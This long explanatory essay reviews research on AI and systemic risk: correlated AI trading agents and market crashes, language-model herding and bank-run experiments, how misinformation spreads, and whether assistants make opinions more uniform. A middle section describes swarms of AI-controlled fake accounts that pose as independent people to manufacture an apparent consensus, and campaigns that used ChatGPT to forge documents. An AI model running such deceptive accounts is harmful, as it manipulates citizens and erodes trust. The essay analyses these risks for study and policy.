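The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, and slower trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

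Provider diversity did help when one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave the clients of one provider an overly pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Diversity made almost no difference when every provider made the same mistake.

Kohli then replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, they added 8.58 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. The three changes to automated trading together cut this to 2.52 points. In 2008, the agents made the final low about 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. In this model, the agents are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes like the one in 2020.

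### How far to trust the simulation

The result about providers depends on the assumption that a client's provider affects the agent's views but not the volatility estimates used in the risk rules. Switching providers therefore can't change when those rules trigger a sale. If clients instead had their AI models decide how to limit losses, clients of the same provider might get the same rule, and concentration could affect market-wide selling.

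The 2020 replay would count some selling twice if AI-advised clients replaced investors who already used volatility targets in 2020, because the historical prices reflect those investors' selling. The replay also leaves out traders who might buy cheaply from the agents, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse.

Kohli's warning index had an out-of-sample R² of 0.56 on simulated economies, not real markets. Its average error was 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median fall of 0.87 points. The index includes an estimate of how strongly selling causes more selling, but its R² was also 0.56 without that estimate. The test therefore doesn't show that measuring this feedback improves forecasts, even in markets that follow the rules of Kohli's simulation.

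### Language models as traders

Two groups of researchers have tested how AI systems behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI systems to repeat a 2009 experiment on herding, which means ignoring your own information and following the crowd. In the original experiment, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done.

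Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models. In one version, following their signals was always the best choice, and the models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, prices adjusted slowly to news, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. There, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

In a June 2026 presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) reported that the models never herded in either version. But the professionals clearly herded in only about 5% to 6% of decisions, so most of the gap between people and models came from other behaviour, such as not trading at all.

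The models also avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 ignored what those trades revealed and valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was the right decision either way.

Instructions could change this. The models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with slow prices when Hansen and Lee told them in which rounds herding was the best choice. Models told only to act as profit-maximising professional traders behaved much as before.

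The experiment also doesn't test what happens when traders rely on the same information. Each trader's signal was drawn independently, so the chance that all eight received a wrong one was about one in 15,000. If all eight relied on one AI model's reading of the same news, and that reading was right 70% of the time, there would be a 30% chance that they all made the same wrong trade, even without copying each other.

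One variation shows how a model's own bias could have this effect. Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, and explained the colours in the instructions. A quarter of all decisions were outright errors, such as selling on good news. Claude 3.5 made all of these errors and got every decision wrong. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have traded in the wrong direction. Llama 3 often made the same trade whether the news was good or bad, so its trades would sometimes have matched Claude 3.5's. Only Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro mostly followed their signals.

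### Runs on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied a different decision, whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. The fund had 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdrew received 1, while the payoff from staying was

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of investors who withdraw. Withdrawals hurt those who stay because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 when 29 others do. It is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others withdraw, so the decision depends on what an investor expects the others to do.

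Some of the AI investors used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. These programs played the game 500,000 times and kept a running estimate of what each choice paid. In one version, staying in the fund paid nothing if it defaulted, although the average payoff from staying was the same as before. The programs withdrew far too often in this version, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Each default lowered a program's estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%. After a few defaults, the program mostly withdrew, so it rarely observed that staying usually paid more.

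The other investors were copies of a language model, DeepSeek R1. They reasoned about average payoffs, so the risk of default barely affected their decisions. But when the right choice depended on what other investors would do, copies with identical instructions made different decisions because they formed different expectations. Some expected the other investors to stay, so they stayed too. Others expected withdrawals, or assumed that staying and withdrawing were equally likely, and withdrew.

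The copies reasoned much more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. In one case that Anand and colleagues examined closely, all 30 copies expected the others to withdraw if their estimates fell below some cutoff, but 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their own estimates fell on different sides of it. When the estimates were more accurate, and so closer together, the copies switched from withdrawing to staying at almost the same value of θ.

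### The argument that shared risk can't be diversified away

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that if many agents share an AI model, adding more agents doesn't remove the risk of a fault in that model. This seems to contradict Kohli's conclusion. Lee also co-wrote the herding study.

In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a shared fault has a 3% chance of occurring and makes every agent lose 1 unit. Each agent also has unrelated losses that average 0.15. The expected loss per agent is 0.18, but they look at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In a very large group the unrelated losses average out, so the worst 5% of cases include every case with the shared fault. The fault is present in three-fifths of them, which makes the average loss per agent 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, however much larger the group gets.

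*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the source of Kohli's 48% figure, argues that errors shared by AI traders don't average out as the number of traders grows, and that they can compound when each trade changes the prices the traders see next.

But the theorem is about adding agents that share a model, not adding models. Suppose ten equal providers each had an independent 3% chance of a fault. The expected loss would still be 0.18, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would fall from 0.75 to about 0.32. This agrees with Kohli's finding that diversity limits the damage from one provider's mistake. Nagaraj and Lee likewise recommend limiting dependence on any single model.

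A second theorem challenges that advice. Suppose every agent uses a different model and their faults are unrelated, but each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to its own. The average loss then becomes 0.15/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.1 in calm markets to 0.6 in a crisis, the average loss rises from about 0.17 to 0.38 for all the agents at once, even though they share no model. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from market data. No experiment has tested whether AI agents copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing this by repeating the herding experiment but giving the agents less time or conflicting signals.

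### Correlated views and correlated trades

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing similar opinions with simultaneous selling. Suppose a million clients all believe that banks will do better than oil companies. They sell oil shares and buy bank shares, which moves both prices but leaves the overall market roughly where it was. If the clients instead disagree about every company but all follow a rule to halve their holdings when volatility doubles, they all sell on the same day.

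Kohli's figure of two independent investors describes opinions, but the simulated crashes come mainly from the rules. Nagaraj and Lee's first theorem assumes a shared fault that already harms every agent, so it doesn't need to explain how similar opinions lead to simultaneous losses. Hansen and Lee measure whether traders copy each other, which can make trades correlated even without similar opinions or shared rules. A finding that language models rarely copy each other is therefore little evidence of whether they would all follow the same risk rule.

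The fund experiment suggests that similar reasoning leads to simultaneous action when the information is also similar. Copies of one model acted almost in unison when they had nearly the same information, but made different decisions when their information differed. Share prices and volatility are public, so a rule based on them gives every investor the same signal.

The design of the agents also matters. Q-learning programs overreacted to losses that didn't make language models overreact, but language models herded once they had instructions on when to do so. Agents built to plan ahead may create another kind of risk. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Switching to a different AI provider might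 not protect those investors.

### The trading data that would decide

Regulators could start by measuring whether AI-advised clients trade together. Kohli shows that they would need only daily totals. Each platform would scale its clients' net trades so that every client's had a variance of 1, and then add them up. For N clients across all platforms,

effective number = N² / variance of the total

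If a million clients trade independently, the variance of their total is one million, and so is the effective number. If they all make the same trade, the variance rises to a million squared and the effective number falls to one. Platforms could add random noise to protect their clients' privacy. In Kohli's tests with 100,000 clients, the noise typically changed the result by only 0.2%.

Regulators can't tell from totals why clients trade together, because bad news makes people sell too. They would need records showing each order's time, AI provider, model version and reason, such as a client's request, a change in the model's output or an automatic risk rule. For comparison, they would also need records from similar accounts run by people. Anand and colleagues already want regulators to collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use.

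Researchers could use such records to test the explanations against each other. If Kohli is right, most of the agents' selling in a fast fall will come from risk rules, and clients with the same rules will sell at about the same rate whichever provider they use. If shared models matter more, clients of one provider will sell together even when their rules and portfolios differ, particularly after that provider updates its model. If agents copy each other under stress, their trades will follow other agents' earlier trades more closely in a crisis than in a calm market, even after adjusting for news and prices.

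Platforms could test Kohli's remedies by slowing sales or varying risk settings for randomly chosen clients. This would show whether those clients' selling became less synchronised, but not how much the remedies would shrink a crash, because clients with and without the changes trade in the same market and face the same prices. To learn that, regulators would have to estimate how far the agents' selling moves prices, publish a forecast before the next sharp fall, and check whether it beats a simple forecast based on recent volatility.

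## Does false information spread like a disease, and does AI spread it further?

A false story usually has to pass from one person to another, as an infection does, so many researchers model it as one. Whether that comparison is accurate is a separate question from whether AI makes matters worse. False stories could spread like a disease even if AI adds little, and AI could also mislead millions of people in a way that doesn't resemble a disease.

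### One source or several

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of contagion. In a simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, contact with one source can be enough. In a complex contagion, a person needs at least two sources, as may be the case for joining a risky protest or believing a story that would seem too odd coming from one friend.

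In a complex contagion, whether a person picks up a story depends on how many sources they hear it from, not on how many times they hear it, so one friend can repeat it forever without effect. By contrast, if a friend with a cold passes it on with probability P at each meeting, the chance of catching it after E meetings is 1 − (1 − P)^E, which keeps rising.

Because of this difference, tight clusters help spread a story that people need to hear from several sources, but they slow the spread of a cold, because infected people keep meeting others who have already had it. Clustering helped the claim about Boston's temperature spread among AI agents in the same way it helps such a story.

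Suppose people stand in a large circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. If one person swaps a neighbour for a friend across the circle, a cold can spread to the far side through that friend. A story that people believe only after hearing it from two others can't spread this way, because the friend hears it from only one person. It would need three ties between the same two neighbourhoods, two to convince the first person and a third to help convince the next. Each swap also removes a local tie, so too many swaps stop the story from spreading around the circle at all.

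Centola and Macy found the same pattern in simulations of 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Replacing a few local ties with random ones sped up a simple contagion but not a complex one, which needed two sources to spread to each person. A moderate number of random ties helped both. Past a critical number of random ties, the complex contagion went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

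The reversal depends on people sticking to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long ties speed up even threshold-based contagion if people sometimes act on fewer sources than they usually need. So a platform that wants to slow a false story can't tell from a network map alone whether to weaken the links between communities or the links within them.

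False stories may also include both simple contagions, which can spread after one exposure, and complex ones, which need exposure to several sources. Centola and Macy classify a juicy rumour as simple and a bizarre urban legend as complex. Somebody might share a shocking post after seeing it once but believe it only after hearing it from several friends.

### True and false news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence. It traced about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjusting for features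 of the original poster's account such as its age and number of followers.

Fact-checkers may pick unusual stories, so three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The results were nearly identical. Removing automated accounts didn't change the main findings either, because bots had sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally. False stories were also more novel than true ones, which may be why people shared them, though the study couldn't establish that.

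False cascades also had longer chains of retweets, but large cascades tend to have longer chains whether the news is true or false. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. They concluded that true and false news may spread by much the same process, with false news simply being more infectious.

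A modest difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. Suppose each post of a true story leads to R = 0.5 further posts on average. The average cascade size is 1/(1 − R), or two posts. If a false story is 70% more infectious, R is 0.85 and the average cascade is nearly seven posts.

This supports part of the comparison with disease, but it doesn't show that seeing a story from one source is enough to make someone share it. A retweet cascade records only one source for each person, even if that person had seen the story from five friends before sharing it. Any retweet cascade will therefore look like a simple contagion.

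Researchers had to infer who passed each story to whom, because Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt about 28,000 of the same cascades under nine sets of assumptions. For cascades of about 100 people or more, the rebuilt versions shared, on average, less than a third of their links with the originals. Changing the assumptions also changed the typical depth, breadth and shape of the cascades. The assumptions can't affect how many people shared a story, so the finding that false news reached more people is more reliable than any claim about the path it took.

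### Which posts will take off

Even if false stories spread further on average, anyone trying to stop them needs to know which ones will. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) examined 150,572 Facebook photos that users had reshared at least five times, and predicted whether each would reach ten reshares. About half did, so the method's accuracy of 79.5% compares with 50% for guessing.

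Nearly all of that accuracy came from timing. A forecast based only on how quickly the early reshares and views arrived was right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for one based only on the photo and its caption. Separate postings of the same photo often got very different numbers of reshares, but Cheng and colleagues could predict fairly well from how each began which would be reshared most.

Forecasting how far a post will spread is much harder before anyone has shared it. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, attempted this for 852 million tweets containing links. They trained their models on three weeks of tweets and tested them on the following week. The best model had an R² of 0.48 on the subset of tweets for which they had complete information, and 0.42 on all tweets. A model that used only the average number of retweets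 on a user's past posts did almost as well. Features of the content, including how well the same link had done before, had an R² below 0.05.

Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is chance. In their simulations, a forecaster who knew the network and each item's reproduction number perfectly could do much better, but small errors in that knowledge sharply reduced the advantage. However, they described content crudely, by its website, subject, posting time and a spam score. Using a current language model to read each post might make more of the variation predictable, although the Facebook photos show that identical content can spread by very different amounts.

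The two studies don't conflict, because a cascade is easier to predict once forecasters have seen it start. The COVID-19 forecasters had the same advantage when they predicted deaths from cases already on record. For AI-written falsehoods, this means a platform can watch for posts that are spreading fast. Any method that claims to predict those posts in advance should have to beat a forecast based on the account's past success.

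### Comparing remedies with a contagion model

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) uses a contagion model to compare ways of slowing false stories. The researchers collected posts about 430 misleading stories from the 2020 US election and found 544 bursts of rapid sharing. In their model, each post makes a story more viral in proportion to the poster's follower count, and the virality fades as the audience runs out or moves on.

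They fitted the model to each burst separately and then simulated what several remedies would have done:

| Simulated remedy | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on the story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove every post after four hours | 56% |
| Reduce the story's virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Persuade users to share 10% less misinformation | 26% |
| Ban verified accounts involved in three separate stories | 13% |
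| Combine mild versions of several measures | 53% |

The first three figures assume the platform acts on every false story. The benefit falls steeply if it acts on only a fifth of them. The mild combination slows only 5% of stories and removes a fifth of those, so it is closer to what a platform might do.

The simulated totals closely matched the real ones for bursts of very different sizes. But the researchers kept only the 454 bursts that the model suited and could reproduce. They also gave each simulation the actual posts from the first five minutes and the actual distribution of follower counts in every later five-minute interval. The fit therefore shows that the model can describe many bursts after the fact, but not that it could have forecast them or that real users would respond to a remedy as they do in the simulation. Some might, for example, post screenshots of a removed story.

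Observing a real remedy gives better evidence than simulating one. X (formerly Twitter) lets users attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* uses other posts to estimate how posts that received a note would have done without one, then compares that estimate with what happened. It reports sizeable drops in engagement after the note appeared. A modeller could check a simulated remedy against results like these before recommending it.

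### Can AI agents fake a consensus?

The most prominent warning about AI and false information concerns fake people more than fake stories. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to the responses they get. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Citizens who saw many seemingly unrelated accounts express the same view might conclude that most people held it, and adopt it themselves.

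If people need several sources before they accept a claim, a single operator can supply them by running a swarm of fake accounts. Someone who would believe a rumour only after three friends did might also believe it after seeing it from three fake accounts they follow, without knowing that all three are really one source.

The evidence for the steps in this argument varies in kind:

| Step | Evidence | What it leaves open |
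|---|---|---|
| AI-written arguments change people's minds | Experiments with people | A leading experiment used AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, not to spread them |
| AI agents can coordinate without central control | Experiments with AI agents | The agents were playing a naming game |
| Fake accounts can win followers and infiltrate communities | Simulation of a social network | Real users may be harder to win over |
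| A committed minority can overturn a group's convention | Experiment with people | The minority were human, and players earned money for matching |
| People will take a swarm for a genuine majority and change their political views | Inference | How many would notice, and how long any change would last |
| Lost trust will weaken elections, courts and other institutions | Inference | Whether other sources of trust would compensate |

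Schroeder and colleagues describe their claims about harm to democracy as conditional and list trends that could limit the harm, such as growing scepticism towards unverified posts. They also cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute some of that campaign's limits to its reliance on human staff, which AI would remove. They may be right, but cheaper labour wouldn't by itself spread the posts to more users.

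### Supply and demand

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the opposing case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that false information is already plentiful and that most people see little of it. The people who consume a lot do so because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions. Demand therefore limits how far it spreads, and AI mainly adds supply. If ten times as many false stories compete for the same readers, each may get a tenth of the attention. They also argue that better-looking fakes would add little, since crude ones already work on people who want to believe them.

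Vosoughi and colleagues' results partly fit this view, because human choices, not bots, explained why false news spread further. But the bots in their data were crude compared with current AI agents. Their finding about novelty also suggests how supply could matter. If people share what is new to them, an operator could use AI to test thousands of versions of a story and promote the one that spreads best.

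The reproduction number, R, helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose R is 0.8, so that each initial false post leads to a cascade of five posts on average. Doubling the number of initial posts at most doubles the total, and has less effect if the posts compete for attention. Raising R to 0.9 also doubles the total, with no extra initial posts. Simon, Altay and Mercier have a strong argument against expecting much from volume alone. Their argument is weaker against AI that makes stories more infectious, and weaker still against a swarm, which exploits people's wish to agree with their peers and doesn't need them to want false news.

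### What AI campaigns have achieved so far

The 2024 elections were the first large test. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

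These findings are evidence against predictions that AI fakes would overwhelm those elections. They are weaker evidence about swarms, because fact-checkers can often recognise a fake video but may never notice an account that posts ordinary-looking opinions. A share of rated items also doesn't measure how many people saw each one.

More recently, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compared AI-made misleading posts on X with other misleading posts. It used a language model to read Community Notes and pick out the posts that users had identified as AI-made. These tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and harmful. AI may therefore have made some posts more infectious, but an entertaining fake may mislead few of the people who share it. The comparison also misses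 AI-made posts that users didn't recognise as AI-made.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) draws on more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes. It reports that users were initially slower to flag AI-made images and videos than other misleading media, but now agree more about them once someone has identified them. Slower flagging could matter because, in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulations, waiting four hours instead of 30 minutes to remove a story left about seven times as many posts.

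In October 2026, OpenAI described two campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

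The comments were the most swarm-like part of these campaigns, and they did badly. The Russian claims did better with the help of a physical organisation and forged evidence, which a contagion model based only on the number of accounts would leave out. An official denial shows that a claim reached someone in government, but it doesn't show that the public believed the claim, and it may have given the claim a larger audience. OpenAI also sees only campaigns that use its own products, and it is more likely to catch clumsy ones. These two campaigns are therefore a poor guide to what a skilled operator could do with a model running on private computers.

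### The prediction that still needs a test

The studies of posts on X test one prediction of the contagion models, that AI-made content will spread further if people are more likely to share it. The argument about swarms depends on another prediction, that several fake accounts can persuade people when one account couldn't. Those studies don't test this, and neither do the experiments on networks of AI agents, because the agents influenced each other and not people.

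Platforms could test whether false information spreads as a simple or a complex contagion using records of what each user saw before deciding whether to share. In a simple contagion, if each source has an independent 2% chance of prompting a share, three sources give a chance of about 6%, and each further source adds slightly less than the one before. In a complex contagion, the chance would stay low for the first source or two and then jump. A swarm of AI-run accounts would be far more useful to its operator if the contagion is complex.

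The records alone wouldn't be enough, because people who follow three accounts that share a story may have been inclined to share it anyway. When a platform discovers a swarm, it could hide a randomly chosen part of the swarm's posts from each user while it investigates. Nobody would see more fake posts than they otherwise would. Researchers could then compare users who had seen posts from one, three or ten of the fake accounts, counting what they shared and surveying them about what they believed.

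The same experiment would test the argument about demand. If demand limits exposure to false stories, users who see fewer of the swarm's posts will replace them with false stories from elsewhere. If supply matters, their total exposure will fall.

It is too late to hide posts at random for the US midterm elections of November 2026, but platforms could still give researchers the exposure records for any swarms of fake accounts they removed, including when each account disappeared. If sharing of a story dropped soon after the accounts disappeared, but sharing of similar stories the swarm had ignored did not, that would be some evidence that the fake accounts had been spreading the story to people who would not otherwise have shared it.

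## Does AI make opinions more alike?

AI could make opinions more alike without spreading false stories. If millions of people ask the same assistant about immigration or taxes, its answers could shift their opinions in the same direction. Researchers call a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or outcomes homogenization. AI can homogenize a society's opinions only if people get similar answers, move towards those answers, and move far enough and for long enough that the change is measurable across the population.

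### Three models of opinion change

Opinion-dynamics models represent an opinion as a number, for example from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and update it by a fixed rule. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) summarises three classic rules. In the DeGroot model, people keep averaging their contacts' opinions until they all agree. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also take in others' opinions but stay attached to their first opinion, so some disagreement lasts. In bounded-confidence models, people respond only to opinions close enough to their own, which can leave several separate clusters of opinion.

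Suppose an assistant has a fixed view, and everyone gives that view a weight of 0.1 in each round:

new opinion = 0.9 × old opinion + 0.1 × assistant's view

In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way to the assistant's opinion, so the spread of opinions (their standard deviation) falls by 10%. After ten rounds, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original spread remains, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

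Now give people an attachment of 0.3 to their first opinion:

new opinion = 0.3 × first opinion + 0.7 × (0.9 × old opinion + 0.1 × assistant's view)

Let D be a person's final distance from the assistant's view, as a fraction of the original distance. Opinions stop changing when D = 0.3 + 0.63 × D, which gives D = 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. So about 81% of the original spread remains, however long people use the assistant.

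| Attachment to first opinion | Spread left after one round | After ten rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 58% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 81% | 81% |

The three forecasts are nearly the same after one round, so a short experiment can't show whether a society's opinions will become uniform or barely change. A forecaster would also need to know how long a round lasts, which could be a day or a year.

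Bounded confidence models, in which people ignore views too far from their own, give a different result. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the assistant's view is 0.5, and people ignore it if their own opinion is more than 0.2 away. Everyone between 0.3 and 0.7 ends up at 0.5, and nobody else moves. The spread falls by only about 3%, although 40% of people now hold the same opinion.

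The weight people give to an AI's opinion is easier to measure than their attachment to their own first opinion. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. But people probably give up a snap judgement about faces more easily than a political conviction, and the experiment's figure doesn't show whether they would later have gone back to their first answer.

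Researchers have seldom tested these models on real opinions. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020) quotes a review's complaint about "a proliferation of theoretical studies and a dearth of empirical work". According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), researchers build many of the models only to show that a few principles are enough to produce a pattern such as consensus or polarization.

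*Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) did run a direct test. It fitted several models to answers from the European Social Survey and used them to predict later years. The models had done well on simulated data, but they couldn't predict the real answers. Most of them "froze" during fitting, which means that their forecast for next year was a copy of this year's data, the same as the no-change baseline.

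### Are the answers alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and used some of them to compare models' answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and scored how closely the lists matched. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

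*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores lack a proper comparison. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

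In the original study, about 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of that similarity comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the models' answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's responses, and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, so the metaphors didn't form two clusters either. This corrects the original study's description, but it makes the models look more uniform. However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study has a sample of human answers to show how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human sample but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the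 submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models with people on a much simpler task. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked for any word at all, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human answers. The census counts exact matches, so it avoids the dispute over similarity scores, but naming a tree is a very different task from taking a position on taxes.

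*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also compared AI with people and found that AI-generated ideas were less varied in all five of its datasets. The difference ranged from small to very large. The AI-generated ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

The evidence that models give less varied answers than people is fairly good, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Switching to another company's assistant may not add much variety, since models from different companies also share many of their mistakes on tests. Changing the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

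### Do people who use AI converge?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group about 8% more novel than stories by people who wrote alone.

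The stories were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one idea from the AI and 0.72 points higher when they could get five. These increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Each writer gained from the AI while the group lost variety, much as each firm in the hiring example gained by adopting the algorithm that left both worse off.

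AI help also made essays more alike, but only with one of the two models tested. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), essays that people wrote alone had a similarity score of 0.1536. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 0.1660, or 8% higher. Essays written with GPT-3, which lacks that training, scored 0.1578, which was not a significant increase, although GPT-3 contributed about as much of the text as InstructGPT. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore be what makes the essays more alike.

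*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled six experiments from four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, with 1,017 participants in total. AI help reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Without one unusual result, the estimate was 0.66. The size of the effect varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

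In a large experiment reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people thought up unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing some examples. Including AI ideas among the examples made people's own ideas more varied.

The difference may come from how people encountered the AI's ideas. AI ideas mixed in with human ones give a person more to consider, whereas a writer who asks an assistant for a starting point may use that instead of looking for their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, describes this second pattern. Writers who worked with AI spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the AI's suggestions.

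The most relevant experiment measured people's opinions as well as their writing, since the two can differ. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

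This shows that an assistant can influence opinions, but not that it makes them more alike. Opinions would converge on the assistant's view if everyone used the version that favoured social media, but they could move further apart if half the population used each version. The survey also came straight after the writing, so the experiment, like the first round in the table above, can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

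### Have AI errors reached human forecasters?

Outside the laboratory, writing style has changed more clearly than opinion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that found language models made writing more uniform and less complex but did not change its core content.

Forecasting sites can help detect changes in belief because they record what people expected on each date and what then happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of a yes for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones.

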